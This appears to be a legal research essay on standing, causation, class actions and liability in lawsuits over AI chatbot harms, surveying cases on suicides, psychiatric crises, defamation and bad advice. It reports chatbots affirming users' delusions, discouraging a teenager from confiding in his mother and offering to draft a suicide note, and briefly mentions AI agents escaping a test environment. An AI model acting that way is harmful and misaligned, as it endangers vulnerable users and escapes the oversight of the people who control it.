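Proportional liability would make the developer pay each person according to the probability that the chatbot caused their injury. If each psychotic episode costs $1 million, each of the 130 people would receive about $231,000, for a total of $30 million, which equals the harm the chatbot caused. Under the ordinary rule, the developer would pay nothing if the chatbot caused 30 cases, or even 99. If it caused 101, the probability that it caused any given claimant's episode would be slightly over half, and the developer could owe the 201 claimants $201 million. The law professor David Rosenberg proposed proportional payments for mass-exposure cases in 1984, largely because they would give companies a better incentive to be careful.

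Some American courts already award damages for a lost chance of survival in medical cases. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor had failed to diagnose a man's stomach cancer. The jury found that the man had a 37.5% chance of survival at the time, so he would probably have died anyway. Massachusetts's highest court still let his widow recover 37.5% of the full damages for his death, but it limited the ruling to medical malpractice.

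Proportional liability compensates people poorly, even if it charges the developer the right amount. In the chatbot example, 100 people would receive money for illnesses the chatbot did not cause, and the 30 real victims would get less than a quarter of what they lost.

It also depends on an accurate estimate of how many people would have become ill anyway. If the true number was 120 rather than 100, the chatbot caused only 10 cases, and the bill should fall from $30 million to $10 million.

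Mixing proportional and ordinary liability could also make a developer pay for more harm than it caused. Suppose the 25 people without a history of psychosis sue in the usual way and recover in full, while the other 105 accept 14% each. The developer would pay $25 million to the first group and $15 million to the second. Together, these payments would exceed the harm it caused by $10 million. To avoid this, courts would have to give partial payments even to people who could prove their cases.

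Federal standing might be an obstacle too. In the mifepristone case, the Court said a plaintiff must show that the defendant "likely" caused the injury, and a 23% probability is not likely in the ordinary sense. Courts often treat this requirement as easier to meet than causation in tort, so 23% might still be enough. But if the plaintiff instead called the added risk itself the injury, under *TransUnion* she could not get damages for it in federal court. If a state adopted proportional liability, its own courts might therefore be the only ones that could apply it.

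Market-share liability solves a different problem, where the victim cannot tell whose product did the harm. Doctors once prescribed the drug DES to prevent miscarriages, and some of the patients' daughters developed cancer years later. About 200 companies had made DES, and few daughters could find out which one had made their mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let them sue companies that together had supplied a substantial share of the market, with each paying in proportion to its sales.

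Most chatbot users know which chatbot they used, so they would not need market-share liability. It might help someone who used several for years before becoming ill. But the drug DES had the same formula whichever company sold it, whereas chatbots behave differently from one another and change with every update. Pennsylvania's highest court rejected the rule for lead paint in 1997, partly because the pigments varied.

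Other reforms have similar gaps. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) discusses strict liability, legal presumptions in favor of claimants, and shared compensation funds. Under strict liability, users would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but they would still have to prove causation. A presumption would shift the burden of disproving causation to the developer, who could meet it against all 130 people by showing that each had a 77% chance of becoming ill anyway. The presumption would help users only if nobody had a reliable estimate of that chance, which is the case now.

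A fund could pay everyone who met certain medical criteria without determining what caused each person's harm, as governments do for some vaccine injuries. Tran questions whether taxpayers should support such a fund for AI, since the public benefit of a private company's product is less clear than that of vaccination. Developers could pay for it instead, but someone would still have to decide how much each developer owed.

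### What a class action can and cannot do

Class actions work well when many people have lost a little in the same way. If a developer's false advertising cost each of a million subscribers $20, few would sue alone, but together they would have a $20 million claim. A class action can also settle shared questions once, such as whether the model was faulty and whether it can cause psychosis.

A judge must first approve, or certify, the class. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Considers Whether Federal Courts May Certify Class Actions* explains that this requires a "rigorous analysis" of whether the case meets the federal rules. In most suits for damages, those rules require that shared questions outweigh individual ones.

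Personal injury cases often fail this test. In *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a settlement class that could have included hundreds of thousands of people exposed to asbestos. They had encountered different products for different lengths of time, and some were dying while others had no symptoms. Chatbot users would be at least as varied, since each has a different medical history and has had different conversations.

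Florida's highest court found a partial solution in *Engle v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (2006), a case about smoking. It broke up a class of perhaps 700,000 smokers because their individual circumstances differed too much, but it preserved some of the jury's findings, including that nicotine is addictive and that smoking causes certain diseases. Thousands of smokers then brought their own suits without having to prove those facts again. A court could likewise decide once whether a chatbot can cause a particular kind of harm (general causation) and leave whether it harmed each plaintiff (specific causation) to individual trials. Each plaintiff would still need a lawyer willing to take their case, so this would do little for people with small losses.

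### Class members without an injury

Doolittle and Bradley (2025), in *Supreme Court to Decide Whether Federal Courts May Certify a Class*, trace another problem to *TransUnion*. The Court held in that case that every class member must have standing to recover damages, but it did not say whether a judge may certify a class that includes uninjured people and remove them later.

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to answer a version of that question in *Laboratory Corp. of America Holdings v. Davis* (2025). Labcorp, a medical testing company, had installed touchscreen check-in kiosks that blind patients could not use without help. Blind patients in California sued under a state law that provides at least $4,000 for each violation, so Labcorp could have owed up to about $500 million a year. The company said that many class members had lost nothing because they preferred to check in at the front desk.

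In June 2025, the Court dismissed the case in one sentence without deciding the question. Howe, in *Justices dismiss dispute over class-certification standards*, says the Court did so because the trial judge had approved two different definitions of the class. The later definition covered only blind people who had been unable to use the kiosks, so it was doubtful whether the case raised the question.

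Kavanaugh, the only dissenter, would have barred any damages class with both injured and uninjured members, because people who are not hurt cannot share an injury with people who are. He also argued that an inflated class can pressure a company into settling, and that the company then passes on the cost through higher prices or lower wages. This concern is weaker where members must prove their losses before collecting, since uninjured people would add little to the total payout.

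According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that companies benefit when a class includes everyone, because if a company won against a narrower class, the people left out could bring the same claim in state court. Public Justice, a legal group that supports plaintiffs, welcomed the dismissal because it left in place the practice of treating absent class members' standing like any other question at class certification.

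Appeals courts still disagree about how many uninjured people a class can include. The Ninth Circuit allows a class that may contain more than a trivial number of them. The First and D.C. Circuits have been stricter, rejecting classes in which roughly 10% and 13% of the members were uninjured. In June 2025, the Sixth Circuit threw out the certification of classes covering about 800,000 General Motors vehicles with allegedly faulty transmissions, largely because the owners' experiences and their states' laws differed. The Supreme Court could have settled the disagreement in a suit against the drug company Takeda, but it declined to hear the case on March 23, 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Painters and Allied Trades District Council 82 Health Care Fund v. Takeda* (2026).

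Even the Ninth Circuit's rule has limits. In the earlier example of a million users and 50 expected crises, 99.995% of a class of all users would not have had a crisis. Lawyers would do better to claim that every subscriber paid too much for a faulty product. That injury is the same for everyone and easy to calculate, but it leaves out free users, and the damages would reflect the subscription price rather than the harm to the 50 people who had crises.

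### Arbitration

Many users may have agreed not to bring a class action. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for American consumers required most disputes to go to arbitration, a private process in which a paid decision-maker replaces the judge and jury. Users also gave up the right to join a class action unless they opted out within 30 days of creating an account, and few are likely to have read the clause in time.

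Courts usually enforce contract terms that require customers to arbitrate individually rather than sue as a class. In *AT&T Mobility LLC v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained that AT&T had charged them $30.22 in sales tax on phones it advertised as free. California law would have let them sue as a class despite their contract, but the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that federal arbitration law overrode the state law. Justice Breyer's dissent quoted an appeals judge's remark that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30." A user with a small loss from a chatbot likewise has little reason to bring a claim alone.

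Arbitration clauses generally do not bind someone who never accepted the terms, such as a neighbor attacked by a delusional user. Children can often cancel contracts they have signed, although companies may still try to enforce them. In September 2025, a mother told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, had tried to force her into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at 15. She said the terms limited the company's liability to $100. Character.AI denied offering her $100 or saying that her claim was limited to that amount.

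Lawyers can also file thousands of individual arbitration claims at once. In 2020, a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 of its workers, so it faced millions of dollars in filing fees before any worker had won. OpenAI's terms reduced this financial pressure by grouping similar claims into batches of up to 50.

Arbitration may help some people whom a federal court would turn away, because arbitrators do not have to follow Article III. A user with a right under a statute but no concrete injury could ask an arbitrator for the fixed sum the statute provides. But an award to one user does not bind the developer in anyone else's case, so every other user would have to file and prove a separate claim.

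## What have courts decided about injury in AI cases?

American courts have issued only a few rulings on whether an AI system injured someone in a way that lets them sue. The plaintiffs who lost had mostly described what the system could do, while those who got further had usually described something it had already done to them or their property. Most of the rulings come from trial judges, whose decisions do not bind other judges. The rulings concern AI in general, private data, or the work that developers use to train their models. None seems to involve someone like Nadia, who relies on a faulty chatbot but has not yet received a dangerous answer.

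*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight new suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs. The best-known suits, over suicides and killings, seldom raise the question of standing because a death is plainly an injury.

### Keeping ChatGPT out of Hawaii

Tamlyn Hunt, a public policy lawyer in Hawaii who campaigns for AI safety, sued OpenAI in May 2025. He asked a federal judge to bar the company's products from the state until it could show it had comprehensive safety measures. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he agreed with a newspaper columnist that no level of government had a realistic plan for dealing with AI's risks. Hunt had already tried and failed to get a safety law introduced in Hawaii.

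He relied on state law, including the rules on public nuisance and defective products. In his complaint, he warned that AI might eliminate professional jobs, disrupt tourism, misrepresent Hawaiian language and culture, and compromise elections.

Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* in 2025. She quoted eight of Hunt's allegations and emphasized the tentative words in each, such as "could face" and "may misappropriate." Under *Clapper*, a future harm must be "certainly impending," and Otake found that these harms depended on a long chain of possibilities. She also thought they were too general to be concrete.

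Hunt had not explained how AI would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii. He argued that his expertise and years of advocacy gave him a personal stake, and cited decisions in which Hawaii's highest court had let knowledgeable campaigners sue. Otake replied that Article III is stricter. She cited a 1988 Ninth Circuit decision that professional knowledge did not give standing to a computer specialist who feared that the military's automated warning systems could start a nuclear war.

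Otake's last reason was that an order against OpenAI would not solve the problem, because other companies could keep offering similar systems in Hawaii. Hunt relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court found it enough that regulating new cars would slightly reduce global warming. Otake distinguished that case because Congress had given Massachusetts a right to challenge the agency's decision, and no statute gave Hunt a similar right.

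This reasoning fits the harms Hunt described, since a travel agent could lose her job to any company's AI. It would fit Ruth's case poorly, because her injury came from one chatbot, and fixing that chatbot would remove the danger whatever its competitors did. If the existence of competitors always defeated an injunction, a court could almost never order a developer to fix anything.

Hunt represented himself. Judges usually read complaints from people who do this generously, but Otake held his to the normal standard because he is a lawyer. She let him try again on every claim except one that applies only to government bodies. OpenAI had also argued that the Constitution leaves the regulation of AI to elected officials, but she did not decide that point.

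Hunt filed a new complaint and again asked for an immediate order against OpenAI. On October 9, 2025, Otake told the company to respond, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reported a week later that OpenAI had repeated its main arguments, that potential future harms are not an injury and that an order against one company would not prevent them. News outlets do not seem to have reported a ruling on the new complaint.

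In her September decision, Otake had also cited *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), which she described as a complaint about AI's risks to humanity. It was mainly a privacy case, in which two law firms accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking people's personal data from social media and other websites to train AI. Brittain (2024), in *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now*, reported that the 204-page complaint included more than three pages on copyright, although the plaintiffs made no copyright claim.

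Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the *Cousart* complaint in two pages because it was so long and unfocused that he could hardly tell whether the claims were any good. He told the plaintiffs they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting," and let them file a shorter version. He did not hold that taking someone's data is harmless, so the case is weak support for an argument about injury.

Four nonprofits are now making a broad safety claim somewhat like Hunt's in a California state court, where Article III does not apply. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The plaintiffs include Public Citizen, which lost the case about tire-pressure warnings. The nonprofits have two advantages over Hunt. They can point to past events, such as the escape of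 hundreds of OpenAI's agents from a test environment in July 2026. They are also suing five developers together, which partly answers the objection that stopping one company would achieve nothing.

### What Gemini could have read

The plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google* complained about a product they used themselves. Google had once asked people to opt in to Gemini, its AI assistant. The plaintiffs said Google later switched it on by default in Gmail and its chat and video-call services, so Gemini tracked their private communications without their consent. Wen, a lawyer whose firm defends technology companies, explains that they listed the sensitive information Gemini "could have" found, including financial and medical details, but did not identify anything it had accessed or used.

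A federal judge in California dismissed the case for lack of standing in July 2026. The plaintiffs could not seek damages for what Gemini might have read. They could not get an injunction either, because they could avoid any future risk by turning the feature off.

A patient named Matt Dinerstein lost a similar case in 2023. The University of Chicago's hospital had given Google several years of anonymized patient records to develop software that would predict patients' medical needs. Dinerstein argued that Google could identify his records by combining them with his phone's location data. In *Dinerstein v. Google*, the Seventh Circuit held that he lacked standing. He had not claimed that Google had tried to identify anyone, and its contract with the hospital prohibited it from doing so.

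The demand for facts is harsher in *Thele* than in *Dinerstein*. Google knows what Gemini accessed, but a plaintiff usually cannot make a company hand over its records until the case survives a motion to dismiss. The lawyers and journalists in *Clapper* had the same difficulty with government surveillance. But Gmail users know what is in their own inboxes. A plaintiff who described a particular email about her cancer treatment, and showed that Gemini had summarized it, would have a much better case than one who listed types of information that people often keep in email.

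Chatbot users have an advantage here, because they can read what the chatbot told them. Owen could show a judge the exact sentence about his pills. But Google's argument about turning the feature off would work against many users who want an injunction, including Nadia. The argument is much less persuasive when a user's injury is dependence or a delusion about the chatbot, since that user may be unable to stop using it.

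### Articles without their authors' names

In the most closely fought standing case about AI, two online news publishers, Raw Story and AlterNet, sued OpenAI in February 2024. They said it had copied thousands of their articles, removed the titles, authors' names and copyright notices, and used the text to train ChatGPT. The federal Digital Millennium Copyright Act bars anyone from removing this information if they have reason to know that doing so will help someone infringe a copyright. The Act allows damages of at least $2,500 per violation without proof of loss, so a thousand articles could cost OpenAI $2.5 million or more.

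Judge Colleen McMahon's *Decision and Order* (2024) dismissed the case. McMahon rejected the publishers' comparison between removing the names and interfering with property, which has long been an injury even if the owner loses no money. She noted that a company can copy an article without breaking this part of the Act if it leaves the names on, and that Congress had passed the rule to prevent fraud and misinformation. The publishers had not identified any user who received one of their articles without its author's name. The stripped copies in OpenAI's training data were therefore much like the terrorist alerts that TransUnion never sent to anyone.

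The publishers also wanted OpenAI to delete the stripped copies, because ChatGPT might reproduce an article without credit in future. OpenAI conceded that this would resemble several traditional wrongs, including unfair competition, but denied that the risk was substantial. McMahon agreed with OpenAI about the risk. She said the likelihood that ChatGPT would copy one of these articles "seems remote," because it draws on text from most of the internet. The publishers had plagiarism statistics, but only for an earlier version of ChatGPT.

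"Remote" may be the wrong word for such a widely used service. If ChatGPT gives a billion answers a day and only one in 100 million copies a passage from one of the publishers' articles without naming them, that is about ten copied passages a day. McMahon seems to have considered the chance that any one answer would copy an article. But the publishers would suffer the injury whichever user received that answer, so they could add up the risk across every conversation. The million chatbot users in the earlier example cannot do this, because each of them faces a separate 1-in-20,000 risk.

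The publishers still needed evidence that the current version of ChatGPT copied articles at all. Programmers who sued over GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, had evidence of this kind from GitHub itself, which had found that about 1% of suggestions contained a long snippet matching code in the training data. In *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, California federal judge Jon Tigar decided in 2023 that this showed a substantial risk of copying, so the programmers could seek an injunction. They could not seek damages until they had examples of Copilot reproducing their own code. In 2024, he let three of them seek damages after they provided such examples.

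McMahon suspected that the publishers' real complaint was that OpenAI had used their articles without paying. She said this part of the Act did not address unpaid use, and she did not say whether such use was an injury.

Another New York judge, Jed Rakoff, who later wrote the opinion in *Popa*, reached the opposite result in a nearly identical case brought by The Intercept, also a news site. He let the site's main claim proceed in November 2024 and published his reasons the following February. Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media Inc v Open AI Inc* (2025) explains that he considered the right to keep an author's name on a work relatively new but thought it protected the same incentive to create as ordinary copyright. He therefore compared the injury to copyright infringement, which American courts have recognized for centuries.

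The outcome depends on which analogue the court chooses. A defamatory letter harms nobody until someone reads it, but photocopying a whole novel without permission can infringe the copyright even if nobody reads the copy. The publishers therefore need a reader who saw the stripped article if their injury resembles defamation or fraud, but not if it resembles infringement. Rakoff's comparison to infringement seems better to me, because the statute protects copyright owners and covers the removal of information only when doing so is likely to help infringement. The 1790 copyright law that Thomas cited in *TransUnion*, which required no proof of loss, also supports it.

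ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these lawsuits, found it odd that Rakoff did not mention McMahon's decision. After the federal courts combined the copyright suits against OpenAI before one judge, Sidney Stein, Raw Story Media pointed out in a motion that every other group of plaintiffs bringing this claim had survived a challenge to its standing. In June 2025, Stein nevertheless refused to reconsider the dismissal, and Raw Story and AlterNet appealed.

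The Second Circuit heard the appeal on March 18, 2026, and ruled for the publishers on December 4. McDermott (2026), in *Second Circuit Gives Publishers Second Chance in Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*, reports that the court vacated the dismissal and sent the case back. The vote was two to one, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*, and the majority held that the publishers had plausibly claimed a real injury. Raw Story (2026) called the decision "a major legal victory." The publishers may now bring their claim, but they still have to prove that OpenAI broke the law.

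McMahon's ruling is therefore no longer good authority for the idea that an AI company can avoid a suit by keeping altered work inside its training data. The appeal is less helpful to people who talk to chatbots. Courts have long treated interference with an author's copyright as an injury, but a user whose chatbot has nudged her toward a false belief has no comparable right in her own opinions.

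### Deaths and psychiatric crises

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, including one based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court, where she had to meet Article III's standing requirements. She did not need a historical analogue to show that her son's death was an injury. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed.

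The standing dispute in Conway's decision was over whether the defendant, Character Technologies, the company behind the service, could assert its users' constitutional right to receive speech. Garcia objected that the company could not assert other people's rights, but Conway held that it could.

Living users can also have clear injuries. Jacob Irwin, a Wisconsin man, sued OpenAI in a California state court in November 2025. He says ChatGPT encouraged his belief that he had discovered a way to travel faster than light, and that he spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals. His situation is similar to Leah's, and the parties will probably argue about whether the chatbot caused his illness.

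People who never used the chatbot may have equally clear injuries. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Adams's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, claiming that ChatGPT had reinforced Soelberg's delusion that she was plotting against him. His own estate sued separately in federal court. Both estates could easily identify an injury. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025) records that in April 2026 a judge let the federal suit go ahead because there was "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve it. The judge was deciding whether one court should wait for the other, not whether anyone had been injured.

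#### Causation

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in a San Francisco state court that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to draft a suicide note. OpenAI answered that he had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had evaded its safeguards and broken OpenAI's terms of use.

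Both accounts could be true, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a crisis line and still make a vulnerable teenager less likely to call it. As with Sophie Rottenberg, the conversations alone cannot show what caused Adam's death. American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, for which others are not legally responsible, though they make exceptions. A jury might have to decide whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death and whether OpenAI should have foreseen it.

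These arguments rarely lead to a dismissal for lack of standing because standing requires a looser causal connection. In *Lexmark International v. Static Control Components* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that Article III requires an injury to be fairly traceable to the defendant but does not require proximate cause, the closer connection that most tort claims need. A parent whose child followed a chatbot's suggestion can usually meet the looser test but may still lose at trial.

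#### Whether a chatbot is a product

A person injured by a defective product can often recover damages without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Developers therefore argue that a chatbot is a service, or simply a source of words, rather than a product. *Winter*, a case about a mushroom guide, supports their argument because the Ninth Circuit held that product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book.

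Judge Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in the conversations. This distinction makes sense for a missing age check. It is harder to apply to a complaint that a model flatters people or agrees with their delusions, because the developer shapes that behavior through training but users encounter it only as words.

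Ruth might fall on the wrong side of this line. Her injury is obvious and the chain of events is short, but the defect is a false sentence about two medicines. She could argue that the developer designed a product that gives confident answers without checking them. The developer would reply that she is suing over the content of an answer, just as the people who ate the mushrooms sued over the content of a book. She could still sue for negligence, but she would then have to prove that the developer was careless.

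#### Free speech

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred Garcia's claims. American courts had dismissed earlier suits that blamed suicides on song lyrics and a role-playing game. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. She thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model count as speech.

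The judge's answer was provisional, and it may not last. People have a right to receive information as well as to speak, and a chatbot's explanation of a tax proposal is useful to a voter even if no human wrote it. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the judge's decision.

The free speech argument would probably be strongest against users with the weakest claims of injury. A state can punish fraud and make companies pay for many physical injuries their products cause, but a court would be much more suspicious of a rule that made a developer pay because its chatbot had changed someone's mind about basic income. Even if Congress declared covert persuasion an injury and the courts accepted this under Article III, a developer could argue that the law punished it for expressing a political opinion.

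### False statements and bad advice

False statements about a named person have a direct historical analogue in defamation. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit about gun rights. ChatGPT produced a summary in which the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. The actual suit had nothing to do with Walters. He sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court. Gibson Dunn (2025), the law firm that defended OpenAI, calls this the first case of its kind against an AI developer.

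OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025 without a trial. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him about its limits and he soon established that the story was false. She also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, and Walters had conceded that he had lost nothing.

Walters might well have had standing in federal court, whether or not Riehl believed the answer. Like the 1,853 TransUnion customers who could sue, he was falsely accused, and the accusation reached someone outside the company. The lack of harm still helped defeat his claim, but under defamation law and after two years of litigation.

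*Starbuck v. Google* involves a similar dispute over who believed the chatbot. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued in a Delaware state court in October 2025 over false claims by Google's AI models, including invented accusations of sexual assault. Google argued that he had misused tools meant for software developers to provoke the errors, and that he had not identified anyone they had misled. If Starbuck is the only person who saw the false statements, he resembles the customers whose alerts TransUnion never sent. His case is much stronger if strangers asked about him and got the same answers. Google's records might show which happened.

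Bad advice about money produces even simpler injuries. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral in 2022 and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline then refused him the discount because its policy did not allow applications after the trip.

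In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Jake Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation after the airline's chatbot gave him a wrong answer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Canadian tribunals do not apply Article III, but Moffatt would easily have met its injury requirement because he had a screenshot of the answer, had relied on it, and could state his loss to the cent.

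## What can state courts, legislatures, attorneys general and European courts do?

A person who lacks standing in federal court can sometimes sue in a state court, because Article III binds only the federal courts. *Article III's Constraints on the Legislative Power* (Beske, 2026) gives examples, including a 2025 case in which a California appeals court allowed a suit under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act without proof of concrete harm. Renetrice Pierre sued under the same Act in federal court and lost her class's jury award because her worry did not count as concrete harm, though she might have kept the award in a California court.

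Other states choose to follow the federal courts. Beske cites decisions from Florida, Indiana and Missouri that borrowed from federal standing cases, and thinks many more states are moving the same way.

### Increased risk in Illinois

The Illinois Supreme Court's *Petta v. Christie Business Holdings* (2025) shows that a state court can be as strict as a federal one. In 2021 someone broke into a Christie Clinic email account, apparently to intercept a payment to one of the clinic's suppliers. The clinic warned patients that the account might have contained their Social Security numbers and health insurance details. Rebecca Petta, a patient, sued for damages on behalf of everyone affected.

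Illinois has its own test for standing. The injury must be "distinct and palpable," fairly traceable to the defendant, and substantially likely to be prevented or remedied by the court. The defendant must raise a lack of standing, whereas in federal court the plaintiff must prove standing. Neither difference helped Petta, because the court held that an increased risk of harm does not give a person standing to seek damages, which is also the rule in *TransUnion*.

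Petta had some evidence of misuse, because somebody had used her phone number and city in a loan application under another name. The court thought it speculative to blame the clinic, because anyone could have found those details elsewhere and the applicant had not used her private information.

Ten months later the same court decided *Fausett v. Walgreen*, a case about a store receipt that showed too many digits of a payment card. Beske notes that the court, without citing Article III cases, found the risk of future injury too speculative. Nadia, who has not yet received a dangerous answer from her faulty chatbot, would therefore gain little by suing for damages in Illinois.

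### A restraining order against OpenAI

State courts can also act before a threatened harm happens. In April 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe asked a San Francisco court for an emergency order concerning her ex-boyfriend's ChatGPT account. Her lawyers at Edelson PC described the danger in *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026).

According to the application, the man became convinced after months of heavy use that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. ChatGPT told him he was a "level 10 in sanity." It also wrote dozens of pseudo-psychological reports about Doe, which he sent to her family, friends and business contacts. In August 2025 OpenAI's safety system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and the company closed it. OpenAI rejected his appeal, then reversed that decision the next day and apologized for the inconvenience.

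Doe reported him to OpenAI that November. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling," but she says she heard nothing more. The man left threatening voicemails and used ChatGPT to encode a death threat. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges of making bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial. On April 8 it dismissed the charges and released him because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to a mental health facility.

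Doe wanted OpenAI to keep him off ChatGPT, tell her if he tried to return, warn the police and anyone else he had targeted, and give her his chat logs. Her lawyers relied on California decisions that let a person seek an injunction against a threatened violation of their rights. California judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer before the case is decided, and a severe threat can make up for a weaker case. Federal judges weigh similar factors, but only if the plaintiff has standing.

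Judge Harold Kahn granted part of the request on April 13. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that he ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on May 6 and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by April 17. OpenAI said it had already suspended the account on April 8, so the suspension order mainly prevented the company from reversing its decision again.

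Doe might have had standing in federal court too. She had already suffered panic attacks and months of harassment, and a particular man had threatened to kill her. OpenAI could have argued, as the government did in *Clapper*, that any future harm depended on someone else's choices, but Doe would have had far better evidence of what this man might do than the *Clapper* plaintiffs had of the government's plans.

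The law professor Eugene Volokh criticized the procedure in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026). OpenAI was free to close the account, but a court order to close it affected the man's right to free speech, and he was not there to defend himself. Volokh accepted that such an order might be justified if a court had found the person had committed a crime and was seriously ill. A court had found this man incompetent, but he had not been convicted. Volokh also thought that one alarming chat title in the application, "Fetal suffocation calculation," probably referred to the man's theories about sleep apnea in pregnancy.

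The order applied to one man's account. It did not require OpenAI to change how ChatGPT responds to other people with delusions.

### What Congress can still do

Beske argues that *TransUnion* prevents Congress from using private lawsuits to stop harm before it happens, because the decision requires anyone seeking damages to show concrete harm.

Her main example is a 2003 law against identity theft. Congress prohibited stores from printing more than the last five digits of a card number on a receipt, and it let customers sue for up to $1,000 even if no thief had used the number. Most people put the receipt in a pocket or throw it away, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, would rarely hear about a violation. The prospect of damages gave customers a reason to check their receipts. Since *TransUnion*, nearly every federal court to consider such a claim has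 held that the customer has no injury.

The example fits chatbots because a regulator cannot see most conversations, and a user who receives a dangerous answer about medicines may be the only person who could report it. If Congress offered users $500 for every such answer, Ruth could collect in federal court because the answer put her in hospital. A user who checked with a pharmacist and never took the pills probably could not, although that user could detect the fault just as well.

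Beske also contrasts *TransUnion* with *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), decided in the same term. Officials at a Georgia college had stopped a student, Chike Uzuegbunam, from speaking about his religion on campus. The U.S. Supreme Court let him sue for nominal damages, a token sum such as one dollar, without proof of financial loss. In Beske's view, the Court protects constitutional rights more generously than rights created by Congress. This comparison is less persuasive than the receipts example, because the officials had silenced Uzuegbunam and the dispute was over whether nominal damages could remedy that injury, while a customer given a bad receipt may have experienced no effect from it.

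Congress can also act, so Beske exaggerates in calling it powerless. It can give the FTC more staff, or let people seek injunctions against substantial and imminent risks. Jonathan Siegel, another law professor, has suggested using *qui tam* suits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the money. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that such a person can have standing, because the government has been injured and has assigned them part of its claim. A *qui tam* law might let users sue over dangerous answers that hurt nobody, although several justices have since questioned whether these suits violate Article II.

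### Rights created by state legislatures

State legislatures have more freedom if their own courts will hear the cases. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, the law behind the suit over Facebook's face templates, allows "any person aggrieved" by a violation to sue for at least $1,000. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a theme park had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for his season pass without the consent the Act requires. The Illinois Supreme Court held that his mother could sue on his behalf without showing any harm beyond the violation. The same court later turned away Petta, but she had sued for negligence, whereas the Act gave the boy a personal right and a way to enforce it.

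California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, is stricter. It took effect in January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service. The operator must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. The operator must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring suicidal users to a crisis line. If the operator knows a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours to take a break.

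California's SB 243 lets a person who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The legislature did not have to use the phrase "injury in fact." In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court gave the same words in the state's Unfair Competition Law their federal meaning, and a judge would probably read SB 243 the same way. The $1,000 minimum would then help people whose harm is real but hard to value in dollars, such as a teenager who lost sleep, but not people who were not harmed.

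The amount a user can recover may depend on how judges count violations. Suppose a 13-year-old talks to a companion chatbot for ten hours without a reminder and is too exhausted to go to school the next day. A judge might count one violation in total or one for each of the three missed reminders, so the minimum damages could be $1,000 or $3,000.

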